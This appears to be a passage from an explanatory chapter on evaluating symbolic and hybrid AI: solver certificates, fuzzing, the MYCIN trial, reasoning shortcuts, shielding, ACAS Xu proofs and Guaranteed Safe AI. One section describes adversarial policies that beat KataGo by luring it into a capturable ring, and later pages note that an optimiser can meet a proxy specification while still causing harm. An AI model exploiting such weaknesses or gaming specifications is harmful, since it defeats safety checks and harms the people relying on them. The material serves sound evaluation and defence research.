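Listing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 40 yes/no facts have about a trillion combinations. Evaluators can instead write each check as a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, which usually finds the answer without trying every case. Let K be the set of rules and C the constraints on which patients are possible (for example, nobody is both male and pregnant).

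- Rules 2 and 5 conflict if *C and severe infection and penicillin allergy* has a solution. The solver returns one, which describes a patient on whom the rules clash.
- A case is missing if *C and no severe infection and no sepsis* has a solution, because none of the rules that recommend a drug would apply.
- A rule r is redundant if *C and (K without r) and not r* has no solution. For rule 3, "not r" means that a patient has sepsis and the program doesn't recommend piperacillin. But rule 1 makes the infection severe and rule 2 then recommends piperacillin, which is a contradiction.

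The hospital should remove conflicts before it looks for redundancy. Contradictory rules imply everything, so a useful new rule for allergic patients with severe infections would look redundant while rules 2 and 5 conflict.

A SAT solver can always reach an answer in principle, although the time it takes can grow exponentially with the number of facts. Richer rules can lose this guarantee. Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations*, contrast propositional logic, which deals only in true and false facts, with first-order logic, which can make statements about all objects of a kind. No algorithm can always decide whether a first-order statement is valid. One standard method eventually confirms any valid statement but may run forever on an invalid one. The hospital can avoid this problem by writing "every drug" as eight separate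 cases. Rules with numerical thresholds need an SMT solver, which extends SAT with arithmetic and other theories.

### Certificates for the engine's answers

These checks are only as reliable as the solver. The hospital could ask for a proof that the solver's code is correct, but such proofs take a lot of work. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof. After its developers added one feature, proving the kernel correct again took about a person-year. Donaldson expects language models to reduce this work by writing proofs that independent programs can check.

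Checking each answer usually takes less work than verifying the solver itself. If a solver returns a solution to a formula, anyone can substitute it and see whether it works. If the solver reports that no solution exists, a proof is needed, and many SAT solvers write one as they run. In DRAT, a widely used format, the proof is a list of new constraints, each of which a checker can confirm by simple deduction.

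For example, a problem might have two yes/no variables, a and b, and four constraints: (a or b), (a or not b), (not a or b), and (not a or not b). The solver logs the new constraint "a". To confirm it, the checker sets a to false. Then (a or b) makes b true and (a or not b) makes b false, which is impossible, so a must be true. The other two constraints then make b both true and false, so the four constraints have no solution. DRAT also permits steps that remove some solutions, provided that at least one remains if any existed. This allows shortcuts such as discarding all but one of a set of cases that mirror each other.

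A checker can be much smaller than a solver, so it is easier to get right. If a bug makes the solver wrongly report that no solution exists, a correct checker will reject the solver's proof.

Some arguments become too long when written in DRAT's basic steps. Suppose three patients each need one of two single rooms. The patients need at least three places and the rooms provide at most two, so adding up the constraints gives the contradiction 3 ≤ 2. A proof by resolution, which combines two "a or b" constraints at a time, grows exponentially with the number of patients. VeriPB's proof format works with sums of 0/1 variables, so it can record the short argument directly. *PBLean* (2026) adds parity constraints and symmetry to the kinds of reasoning that this format handles well.

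The checker itself may have bugs, so researchers have formally verified some checkers. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes a full chain in which the solver logs its proof, VeriPB expands it into explicit steps, and CakePB, a formally verified checker, accepts or rejects the result. PBLean does the final check in Lean, a proof assistant. PBLean's developers proved the checking function sound once and now run it as compiled code. Proof logging has also spread to optimisers, which must show that no better solution exists. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) merges the logs of two cooperating solvers into a single proof.

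Planning programs, which look for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, can divide the work in the same way. A plan validator checks that each action is possible when its turn comes and that the final state meets the goal. This shows that a hospital robot's 12-step delivery route works, but not that a shorter route is impossible. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) supplies that evidence with a certificate that describes a set of situations. For the robot, the proof would show that the set includes the starting point, that no action leads out of it before the 12th step, and that it contains no situation where the goal is reached in fewer than 12 steps. A verifier can check this in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the certificate.

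A certificate covers only the formula that the solver received. *RPX* (2026), a system that certifies rewritten optimisation problems, does not establish whether the original formula captured what the user described in words. Its acceptance program has also not yet been formally verified. In the hospital, a certificate could confirm that no listed patient receives two conflicting recommendations, even if someone had entered the wrong threshold for kidney failure.

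### Random testing of solvers

When a solver's answers come without certificates, evaluators can search for bugs by fuzzing, or running the solver on large numbers of generated inputs. They still need an oracle, a way to tell whether an answer is correct. They can run two solvers on the same formula, since opposite answers prove that at least one solver is wrong, or they can substitute a claimed solution into the formula to check that it holds.

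*Once4All* (2025) used both methods on Z3 and cvc5, two widely used SMT solvers. It asked a language model to write formula generators and then ran about ten million tests. It identified and reported 45 bugs from the 727 formulas that triggered a problem. Developers confirmed 43 of the bugs and had fixed 40 by the time of writing. Thirty-five of the bugs were crashes, six were invalid solutions, and four were cases in which a solver was wrong about whether a solution existed. Three of the Z3 bugs had been present for more than six years.

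In *Typed Template Fuzzing*, Maltsis and Winterer (2026) ran a six-month campaign across 27 programs and reported another 20 bugs each in cvc5 and Z3. Developers confirmed 19 in cvc5 and 18 in Z3. One Z3 bug involved a formula that reduces to 12 = b × a/0.57936, where a and b are whole numbers. No solution exists, because a × b must be a whole number but would have to equal about 6.95. Z3 returned a solution.

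These counts show that mature solvers still make mistakes, which is a good reason to ask for certificates. Like a red team's results, they don't measure the failure rate a user should expect, and most of the bugs stop the solver visibly instead of producing a wrong answer. Donaldson points out that the number of bugs a fuzzer finds also depends on how reliable the program already was and how much it had been tested. In the 24-hour comparison in *Once4All*, the fuzzers mostly reached less than half of each solver's code, so a campaign that finds nothing new may have missed the faulty part.

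### The blinded trial of MYCIN

Rules can be false even when the rule base is consistent and the engine is correct. In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. "All antibiotics cure viral infections; amoxicillin is an antibiotic; so amoxicillin cures viral infections" is valid, so a solver would not flag it, although its first premise is false. Renkhoff and colleagues describe tools that look for support for a stored fact in other databases or on the web, and one that attaches dates to facts that are true only for a time. Such tools might catch an outdated drug name, but experts are needed to judge whether a recommendation is good medicine.

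MYCIN's developers obtained that judgement in a trial that remains a model for testing systems without an answer key. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) used ten difficult cases of meningitis, chosen by a doctor who did not know the program's methods. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor (resident) and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions per case.

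Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the prescriptions. The prescriptions were in random order and a standard format, and the specialists did not know that one prescriber was a computer. Each specialist first wrote their own recommendation, then rated every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. This produced 800 ratings.

| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable | Cases acceptable to most judges | Cases with a treatable pathogen left uncovered |
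|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% | 3 to 5 of 10 | 0 or 1 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN's score of 65% would have looked poor without the human prescribers' scores for comparison. Much of the shortfall came from disagreement among the judges. In one case, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin alone. The other four judges preferred penicillin with a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. In another case, most judges thought the patient needed tuberculosis drugs, but two rejected them. A perfect score was hardly possible on these cases, so it is better to compare MYCIN with the human prescribers than with 100%.

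The choice of oracle also changed the ranking. One Stanford specialist received only 42.5% approval but never left a treatable pathogen uncovered, while the highest-rated specialist left one uncovered. Scoring only the number of pathogens covered rewards overprescribing. The doctors who treated the patients covered every treatable pathogen, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight one drug or none would have been enough. Expert judges can penalise overprescribing in their ratings, but they also disagree with each other.

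The trial shows that MYCIN performed at about the level of the specialists, but not that it was better than the best of them, since 65% and 62.5% differ by only two ratings out of 80. The ratings also came in groups of eight for each prescription, so they carry less information than 80 independent judgements. Even if the ten cases had been a random sample, seven successes in ten would give a 95% confidence interval from about 35% to 93%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the small number of cases and call for tests in a clinical setting. Every prescriber worked from a prepared summary, so the trial could not show what would happen if a nurse left out an allergy.

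### Robustness at the edge of the knowledge and under rewording

A rule base handles the combinations its rules cover exactly as written, however rare they are. Outside its encoded knowledge, it may have no rule to apply, or it may apply one that was never meant for the situation. Having no rule is safer if the program then refers the patient to a doctor. An example of a misapplied rule is when a new virus causes fever, low blood pressure and organ failure. The record matches the description of sepsis, so rule 3 recommends piperacillin, which has no effect on viruses. The program gives no warning because nothing is unusual under its rules. To test for this, evaluators need cases from outside the rules' intended scope, ideally from people who didn't write the rules.

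Symbolic systems should also give the same result when someone rewords a problem without changing its meaning. An evaluator can test this by shuffling the six rules and running the same patients again, which can reveal a conflict that the original order may have hidden. For example, if the engine stops at the first rule that gives a verdict on a drug, an allergic patient with a severe infection receives piperacillin when rule 2 comes before rule 5, but not when rule 5 comes first.

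Solvers have a related weakness called instability. Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues built a tool called *Mariposa* (2023) to measure it on 17,043 queries from projects that prove software correct. They made over three million variants of these queries, for example by renaming variables, and found that a significant number of proofs succeeded or failed depending on the variant. Newer solver versions were often less stable. Donaldson reports that code at Amazon Web Services has stopped passing verification after small, seemingly unrelated edits, and that this has delayed releases of one product. Instability typically makes a solver time out or give up and rarely makes it return a false answer, so it mostly harms reliability.

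Some of this instability can be fixed. *A Deeper Look at Depth* (2026) traces one cause to the way solvers handle rules about all objects of a kind. To make sure it stops, a solver limits how many steps a derived fact may be from the original formula. Some solvers counted those steps differently depending on the order in which they derived facts, so reordering a formula could push a necessary fact past the limit. Correcting the count reduced changes of outcome by 94% on *Mariposa*'s most unstable queries. *Sundance* (2026) still judges that no existing remedy fully solves the problem.

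### Reliability and heavy-tailed run times

A doctor who needs an answer within a minute cannot use a solver that takes a day. Average run time is a poor guide to the risk of delay, because some solvers finish most problems quickly but take enormously longer on a few. The cause is often an unlucky early choice. A solver that sets one variable wrongly may have to search a vast number of combinations before ruling that value out.

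In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of a very long run falls only slowly as the time increases:

P(T > t) ≈ c/tᵅ

where T is the run time, c is a constant and α is below 2. The variance is then infinite, and if α is 1 or less, so is the mean. Suppose the chance that a run takes more than t seconds is 1/√t, for t of at least 1. Half of the runs finish within 4 seconds, but 10% take more than 100 seconds and 1% take more than 10,000, or nearly three hours. If the tail were exponential with the same median, fewer than one run in 10 million would pass 100 seconds. With the heavy tail, the average of the recorded times keeps tending upwards as the evaluator adds runs, because sooner or later an even longer one turns up.

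Random restarts can remove much of this risk. Suppose the solver stops after 4 seconds and tries again with different random choices, and each attempt has a 50% chance of success. The chance of having no answer after ten attempts, or 40 seconds, is then about 0.1%, compared with 16% for a single uninterrupted run of the same length. Restarts help less when the problem is hard for every sequence of choices.

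Real solvers' run times can vary widely even when the problem stays the same. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026) found that reordering equivalent constraints changed run times by more than 25%, although the time to show that no solution existed was largely unaffected. In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) compared equivalent queries from three software domains and found that slower queries tended to be less stable. They measured instability by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. This measure makes queries easy to compare, but when run times have a heavy tail, it depends strongly on the evaluator's time limit. Some runs never end, and two of the five cvc5 bugs in *ELFuzz* (2025) were infinite loops.

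For a hospital, the most useful measure is the share of realistic cases that finish before the deadline, with every timeout counted as a failure. In the example above, 13% of single runs would miss a one-minute deadline. A program of 300 simple rules should meet that deadline because it can check them all in a fraction of a second, so its failure rate depends on how often patients trigger a faulty rule.

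### Safety and the missing constraint

Symbolic methods can rule out a stated harm for every possible input. A hospital can confirm that its prescribing program never recommends a penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy by asking a solver for a counterexample and checking the certificate that none exists. But the proof relies on a list of which drugs are penicillins. If a pharmacist adds a new brand and forgets to mark it as a penicillin, the proof still succeeds and the program can recommend the drug to allergic patients. The same can happen if a patient's allergy is recorded only in the notes.

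Omissions matter even more when a solver optimises, because it will choose an unacceptable solution if that solution costs least and no rule excludes it. Suppose a hospital asks for the cheapest combination of drugs that covers the likely bacteria. Gentamicin and vancomycin can both damage the kidneys, and most doctors would hesitate to give them together. If nobody has written a constraint against combining them, the solver will choose the pair whenever it costs least, even if its reasoning is correct.

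The specification should therefore come from a hazard analysis, and each serious harm should become a constraint or a condition for referral. People who did not write the rules should review these constraints and conditions. They can also use the solver to find the cheapest or most extreme treatments the constraints allow, since an unacceptable result may reveal a missing constraint that everyone took for granted.

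### Traceable reasoning and the brittleness objection

Advocates of symbolic AI see its strength as reasoning that people can inspect. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) lists 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, including explanation, deduction and the ability to revise conclusions when new information arrives. Its example is Cyc, a very large collection of common-sense facts and rules that Lenat started in 1984. Such a system can show every step behind an answer and the source of each fact it used, so a reviewer can audit even a long argument. Lenat and Marcus contrast this with language models of the time, which invented references and gave contradictory answers about whether Romeo dies.

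Lenat and Marcus also acknowledge that a logic rich enough to express anything people can say in English makes the reasoning engine much too slow, so most symbolic systems use a simpler language. They say Cyc has workarounds that let it reason in a very expressive logic in real time. They still conclude that a trustworthy general AI will have to combine symbolic reasoning with language models.

Critics object that expert systems are brittle, meaning that they perform well inside their domain but fail abruptly just outside it, often without any sign of difficulty. Cyc was Lenat's attempt to fix this by supplying the background knowledge that narrow systems lacked. Adding knowledge widens the domain, but the system can still fail outside it. Lenat and Marcus note that almost everything people know is true only by default, and somebody must think of each default's exceptions and write them down.

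Traceability answers part of the objection. When a doctor disputes a recommendation, the trace leads to the rule responsible, and a specialist can correct it for all future patients. This is an advantage over a neural network, where retraining to fix one error may introduce others. The trace is less helpful when the fault is a missing rule, because it shows only the steps the engine took. For the patient with the new virus, it would show a correct application of rule 3. Lenat and Marcus also want an AI to identify the limits of its knowledge. That would help here, but the program would need to detect that this patient differs from the ones the rules were written for.

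The case for trusting symbolic AI is therefore strongest in narrow domains, such as drug interactions, where experts can list the relevant facts and keep the list up to date. MYCIN's results fit this pattern, since the trial covered only meningitis. On an open ward, the hospital would also need to record every referral and every time a doctor overrides the program. Several overrides for patients with similar symptoms may be the first evidence that a rule is missing.

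## Hybrid AI: when learned and symbolic parts are joined

A rule base can use only the facts that someone has entered. A hybrid system can obtain more facts by using a network to read a nurse's notes or a scan. It can also use rules to stop a network from doing something dangerous. In either case the parts affect one another, so testing the network and the rules separately doesn't establish how well they work together.

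### What each arrangement lets an evaluator conclude

| Arrangement | Example | What a correct symbolic part guarantees | What needs separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network feeds a reasoner | A network reads handwritten digits and a program adds them | The answer is right if every symbol is right | How often the network reads the symbols correctly |
| A reasoner constrains a network | Rules block a robot's unsafe moves | The robot never makes a forbidden move, if the rules receive the true situation | Whether the sensors and the model of the surroundings are accurate |
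| A generator proposes and a checker accepts | A language model writes a proof and a program checks it | Every accepted output meets the formal requirement | Whether the requirement matches what people meant, and how often an output passes |

Published taxonomies sort hybrids by how their parts connect, not by what they guarantee. The best known, by the computer scientist Henry Kautz, has six categories. These include symbolic searches that call a network and networks that call a symbolic solver. Another category covers any network whose inputs and outputs are symbols, such as a program that translates text. Such a program may contain no rules to check, so an evaluator can conclude nothing more about it from the label "neurosymbolic". Renkhoff and colleagues find Kautz's categories hard to tell apart and note that some have no working examples.

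They compare it with a simpler taxonomy by D. Yu and other researchers (unconnected with the MYCIN trial). In "learning for reasoning", a network helps a symbolic solver. In "reasoning for learning", symbols guide or limit a network, and in "learning-reasoning" each part feeds the other. But the same safety rules can fall into any of these groups. They count as reasoning for learning if they restrict a network's options in advance, and as learning for reasoning if they replace an unsafe choice afterwards. If the network also receives feedback about the replacement, they count as learning-reasoning. All three arrangements give the same guarantee that no unsafe action gets through.

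van Bekkum, de Boer and colleagues (2021), in *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems*, break hybrids into smaller building blocks. One of their patterns contains a trap for evaluators. A network labels an image, and a separate reasoner then uses background knowledge to justify the label. The justification has no connection with the network's own calculation, so a convincing explanation is not evidence that the network had a sound basis for its answer.

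Renkhoff and colleagues also found that existing methods for testing networks and checking logic are only partly sufficient for hybrids, even for testing the parts separately. The methods suit DeepProbLog, in which networks recognise digits or colours and a probabilistic logic program reasons about them. An evaluator can test the networks with altered images and verify the logic because it is propositional. The researchers found no suitable test framework for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. The program's search cannot cover every position, and no human can supply reliable answers to check its moves against because it plays better than any human.

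Later publications suggest that the gap remains. In the policy report *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, Carchidi (2026) still asks the US government to start a research agenda on evaluation metrics for safety-critical neurosymbolic systems. *NeuroStrata* (2025) proposes a way to build autonomous systems that are easier to test and verify, but the method has open challenges and is not yet established.

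### How errors spread from network to reasoner

Suppose a network reads ten facts from a patient's chart, each with 98% accuracy, and the reasoner needs all of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten facts are right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. To raise this to 99%, the network would have to read each fact with about 99.9% accuracy.

If errors are not independent, the share of charts with all ten facts read correctly can be between 80% and 98%. It is 80% if no two errors occur on the same chart, because each of the ten facts is then wrong on a different 2% of charts. It is 98% if the ten facts are always right or wrong together. Most real systems probably fall in between. Suppose 5% of charts are blurred, and the network reads each fact on these charts with 60% accuracy but makes no mistakes on clear ones. Its accuracy per fact is still 98%, but it gets all ten right on about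 95% of charts. The hospital could avoid these errors by having a person read the blurred charts.

But dependence between failures makes a design that relies on a backup less reliable, as it did for programs that vote on an answer. Two readers that each miss 2% of allergies can miss the same 2% if they fail on the same blurred charts.

A wrong fact doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, since another fact may rule out the same drug. Evaluators should therefore score the final answers as well as the individual facts, and record which facts are wrong together.

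Symbolic rules can catch some of a neural network's errors. *Unlocking the Potential of Generative AI through Neuro-Symbolic Architectures* (Bougzime, Jabbar and colleagues) describes a driving system whose rules flag a stop sign detected in the middle of a highway, which prompts the network to process the scene again. This works only for implausible errors. The rules would not flag a misread speed limit if the wrong limit also suited the road.

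Some hybrids pass probabilities to the reasoner instead of firm facts. Suppose small changes to a chart's image can move the probability of "severe infection" between 0.90 and 0.97, and that of "penicillin allergy" between 0.80 and 0.95. If the two are independent, the probability that both hold lies between 0.72 and 0.92. An evaluator can get the first two ranges from methods that bound a network's outputs, then use the reasoner's logic to calculate the third.

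Proving that a hybrid system is robust becomes difficult when it has many symbols. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) shows that the exact problem is NP^#P-hard, so no known method can solve every large case in a practical time. The paper proposes an approximate method that uses looser bounds. As with networks alone, such bounds can fail to confirm that a robust system is robust. Even a successful proof assumes that the network's "penicillin allergy" symbol detects allergies.

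### Reasoning shortcuts

That assumption can fail without lowering the accuracy score. Developers often train a hybrid only on final answers, because labels for every intermediate concept are expensive. The network may then learn the wrong concepts and still produce the right answers. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

Exclusive-or (XOR) is a simple example. Its result is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose a network reads two handwritten bits and a fixed rule calculates the XOR of its readings, but the network has learned to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

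| True bits | Network's reading | Correct XOR | XOR of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, yet all the answers are still right. More examples can't fix this, because the table already covers every case. Addition would expose the swap, because the network would read 0 + 0 as 1 + 1, giving 2 instead of 0.

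Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use this contrast to explain a theoretical result. It applies when the same network reads each of *k* inputs separately. If the rule gives a different answer for each repeated value, such as (0, 0) and (1, 1), then as the answer error approaches zero,

concept error ≤ constant × (answer error)^(1/k)

Addition meets the condition, unlike XOR. But the bound weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows. With ten inputs and an answer error of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.63 times the constant, so the bound constrains the concepts only weakly.

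Shortcuts can cause harm when the rules change. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops correctly. If engineers then allow the car to pass red lights in an emergency when no pedestrians are present, the same mistake could send it towards a person. A formal proof that the car always stops when the "pedestrian" symbol is active would not prevent this, because the network would not have activated that symbol.

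To measure the problem, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, built rsbench, a set of tasks designed to induce shortcuts. It scores answers and concepts separately with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false detections. These are average scores over ten training runs for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, another neurosymbolic system:

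| Task | DeepProbLog: answers | DeepProbLog: concepts | Logic Tensor Networks: answers | Logic Tensor Networks: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding digits, with limited training combinations | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Patterns of shapes and colours | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Simulated driving | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.46 |

When Bortolotti and colleagues added an emergency exception to the driving rules, DeepProbLog's answer score fell from 0.80 to 0.62 and Logic Tensor Networks' from 0.82 to 0.72. An ordinary network's score fell further, from 0.93 to 0.47, while that of a model built on CLIP, a large pretrained image model, fell from 0.90 to 0.81. The hybrids' rules therefore gave some protection, but less than better perception did. The tasks are meant to provoke shortcuts, so the scores do not measure how common shortcuts are elsewhere.

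Developers can use a tool in rsbench to check for possible shortcuts before training a model. It counts the ways of assigning concepts that would produce the correct answer for every training example, so a count above 1 means that a shortcut is possible. For the AND of three bits, the count is 6, because the network could put the bits in any order. For the XOR of three bits, it is 24, because the network could also flip any two of them. With only one training example, the XOR count rises to 192.

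Labelling the concepts is the only general remedy that Bortolotti and colleagues consider certain to work. Developers can also train the network on several tasks that use the same concepts, or make it read each object separately. Reading objects separately prevents the network from swapping the order of two digits, but in the XOR example it can still read 0 as 1 and 1 as 0. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) found that how well such remedies work depends on the model and the task. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports very good results on rsbench with a few labelled prototypes (typical examples), though these results come from the method's own developers.

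Another approach is to make the system represent uncertainty about its concepts. Many hybrids cannot do this properly because they treat concepts as independent, according to research cited in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026). For example, if the XOR of two bits is 1, the bits may be (0, 1) or (1, 0). A system that gives each bit an independent 50% chance of being 1 also assigns a 25% probability to each of (0, 0) and (1, 1), whose XOR is 0.

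### Shielding step by step

A shield stops a learned policy from taking actions that could lead to harm. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues set out the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). For example, a delivery robot might be moving towards a wall. At each step it raises its speed by one, lowers it by one or keeps it the same, then moves as many squares as its new speed.

1. Engineers write the safety requirement in temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. Here, the robot must never hit the wall.
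2. They build a model of the environment that lists which states can follow each action. A state consists of the robot's speed and the number of free squares ahead.
3. A program finds the states from which the robot can stay safe indefinitely. It starts with W₀, the set of all states without a collision, and repeatedly removes states that offer no safe action until nothing changes:

   Wᵢ₊₁ = {s in Wᵢ : some action keeps every possible next state in Wᵢ}

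4. While the robot runs, the shield allows only actions that keep it in this final set. It can either give the policy a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe choice.

Suppose the robot is moving at speed 2 with three free squares ahead. If it accelerated to 3, it would use up all three squares and then collide on the next step, when it would have to move at least two more. The shield therefore blocks acceleration. It allows the robot to stay at speed 2, because the robot could then slow to 1, move into the last free square and stop.

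The guarantee requires a correct model of the environment. If the floor is wet and the robot sometimes fails to slow down, staying at speed 2 can end in a collision. Perception must also be correct. If the sensor reports three free squares when there are only two, the shield allows the robot to stay at speed 2 without enough room to stop. The robot must also start in a state from which it can stay safe.

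Engineers can allow for known errors. If the reading may be off by one square, the shield can require an action that is safe for every distance the reading might represent. In this example, the robot would have to slow down immediately. With a larger margin, the robot might be unable to do its job.

A shield also does not guarantee good performance. Renkhoff and colleagues report that REVEL, which keeps a verified shield around a policy as it learns, outperformed a standard learning method on 7 of 10 benchmarks, but outperformed a safety-constrained method on only 4.

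### Collision avoidance and the closed loop

Engineers can try to prove that a network's outputs are good instead of blocking them. A common test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. An early design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate the table.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked these networks with a new solver. Each network has 300 hidden units and five inputs, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft. One requirement was that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The solver proved several such requirements for whole ranges of inputs and found counterexamples to others.

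Each of these requirements concerns a single piece of advice, but a collision results from a sequence of advice and movement. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Julian and Kochenderfer therefore combined bounds on the networks' outputs with limits on how the aircraft can move. They calculated every way an encounter could unfold and proved that networks for systems inspired by the ACAS X family were safe within those limits. When they relaxed the limits, unsafe encounters became possible.

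In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions and found encounters in which aircraft following the networks' advice collided. This happened even though they assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight. Proofs about individual outputs can therefore leave open the most important safety question, which is whether following the advice prevents collisions. The result does not mean that the operational ACAS Xu is unsafe, because the networks imitate an early prototype.

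### Attacks on Go programs

Combining a neural network with search doesn't necessarily make the system robust. Attacks have succeeded against KataGo, an open-source program with the same general design as AlphaGo Zero. This contradicts Renkhoff and colleagues, who considered robustness a low priority for AlphaGo Zero because deliberate manipulation would be "unlikely and futile".

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a policy specifically to beat KataGo. The policy won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it didn't play Go well in general. It got KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured the group. The attack also worked on other strong programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

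KataGo's search, like AlphaZero's, relies on the network's evaluations. If the network rates a doomed group as safe, the search may spend little time on the moves that would show the group is in danger. Extra search made the attack less successful but didn't eliminate the weakness.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training on hand-built examples of the attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers overcame all three, mostly with variations on the ring. Replaying an old attack would have made the defences look much better than they were, so an evaluator should train a new attacker against each defence.

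### Checking what a generator proposes

Even an unreliable generator can be useful if a trustworthy checker examines each output. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes several systems of this kind, including VeriPlan. In VeriPlan, a language model writes plans, and a model checker tests possible sequences of events against formal requirements. The evaluator does not have to understand how the language model produced a plan.

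If the checker makes mistakes, the quality of the generator still matters. Suppose the checker accepts every good output and 1% of bad ones. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are good, it accepts those 100 and 9 bad ones, so 92% of the accepted outputs are good. If only 10 are good, it accepts those and about 10 bad ones, so only about half of the accepted outputs are good. The same problem arises when developers let a weak generator keep trying until an output passes.

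Proof assistants such as Lean are very unlikely to accept an invalid proof. A language model can write a proof in Lean's formal language, and a small core program then checks every step. If this program is correct and the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones, the formal statement follows from those axioms. But that statement may not express what its author meant.

A hospital might want a proof that a treatment plan never uses more of a drug than the pharmacy has. Someone writes this as *stock − use ≥ 0*, with both amounts as natural numbers. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 50 − 400 is 0 and the condition holds for every plan, even one that uses more than the pharmacy has. A statement can also be provable just because its assumptions contradict each other.

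Evaluators therefore need to test the formal statement as well as the proof. They can check that it rejects plans that should fail and that its assumptions can all hold at once. A specialist who can read the formal language should also compare the statement with the original request.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Guaranteed Safe AI is a proposal to apply this kind of checking to an AI system's effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in safety-critical AI, because testers may miss serious failures and conditions may change after the test. They want a quantitative guarantee based on three components:

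- A world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

The AI itself can remain a black box. Each component can vary in strength. For instance, a verifier might produce a short proof that people can read, or only a sound upper limit on the chance of failure.

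The world may be too complex to model accurately, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, a policy proven safe for *n* steps in the model should be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, this bound is 98.6% over 14 steps but only 37% over 1,000, which may be too weak a guarantee to use.

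People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying safety for a whole set of possible human behaviours instead of predicting what people will do. The larger this set, the fewer actions the verifier can approve. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. Even so, people might not be able to build and inspect such a model, and an AI can cause an accident without a reliable plan. They reply more convincingly that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world. Building a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so that others can challenge them.

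The safety specification is difficult to write because no precise definition of "harm" covers every case. Developers can use a measurable substitute, but an AI that optimises strongly for it may satisfy it while still causing harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with narrow requirements, such as a DNA synthesiser that cannot produce certain pathogens. They also point out that engineers can specify that a car must not crash even if they can't define exactly what a pedestrian looks like. Some of the specifications they consider use neural networks to recognise human concepts. If these networks learn reasoning shortcuts, the proof may concern the wrong concepts.

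Critics object that the verifier would be expensive and hard to scale, because proving even simple properties of software takes a lot of expert work. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to automate much of this work. They propose to train one model to translate informal mathematics into formal statements and another to prove them. They would treat a translation as correct if the second model can prove it and it helps to prove other statements, as the informal version does. This test would filter out many trivial statements, but it would not show that a medical specification captures what doctors want.

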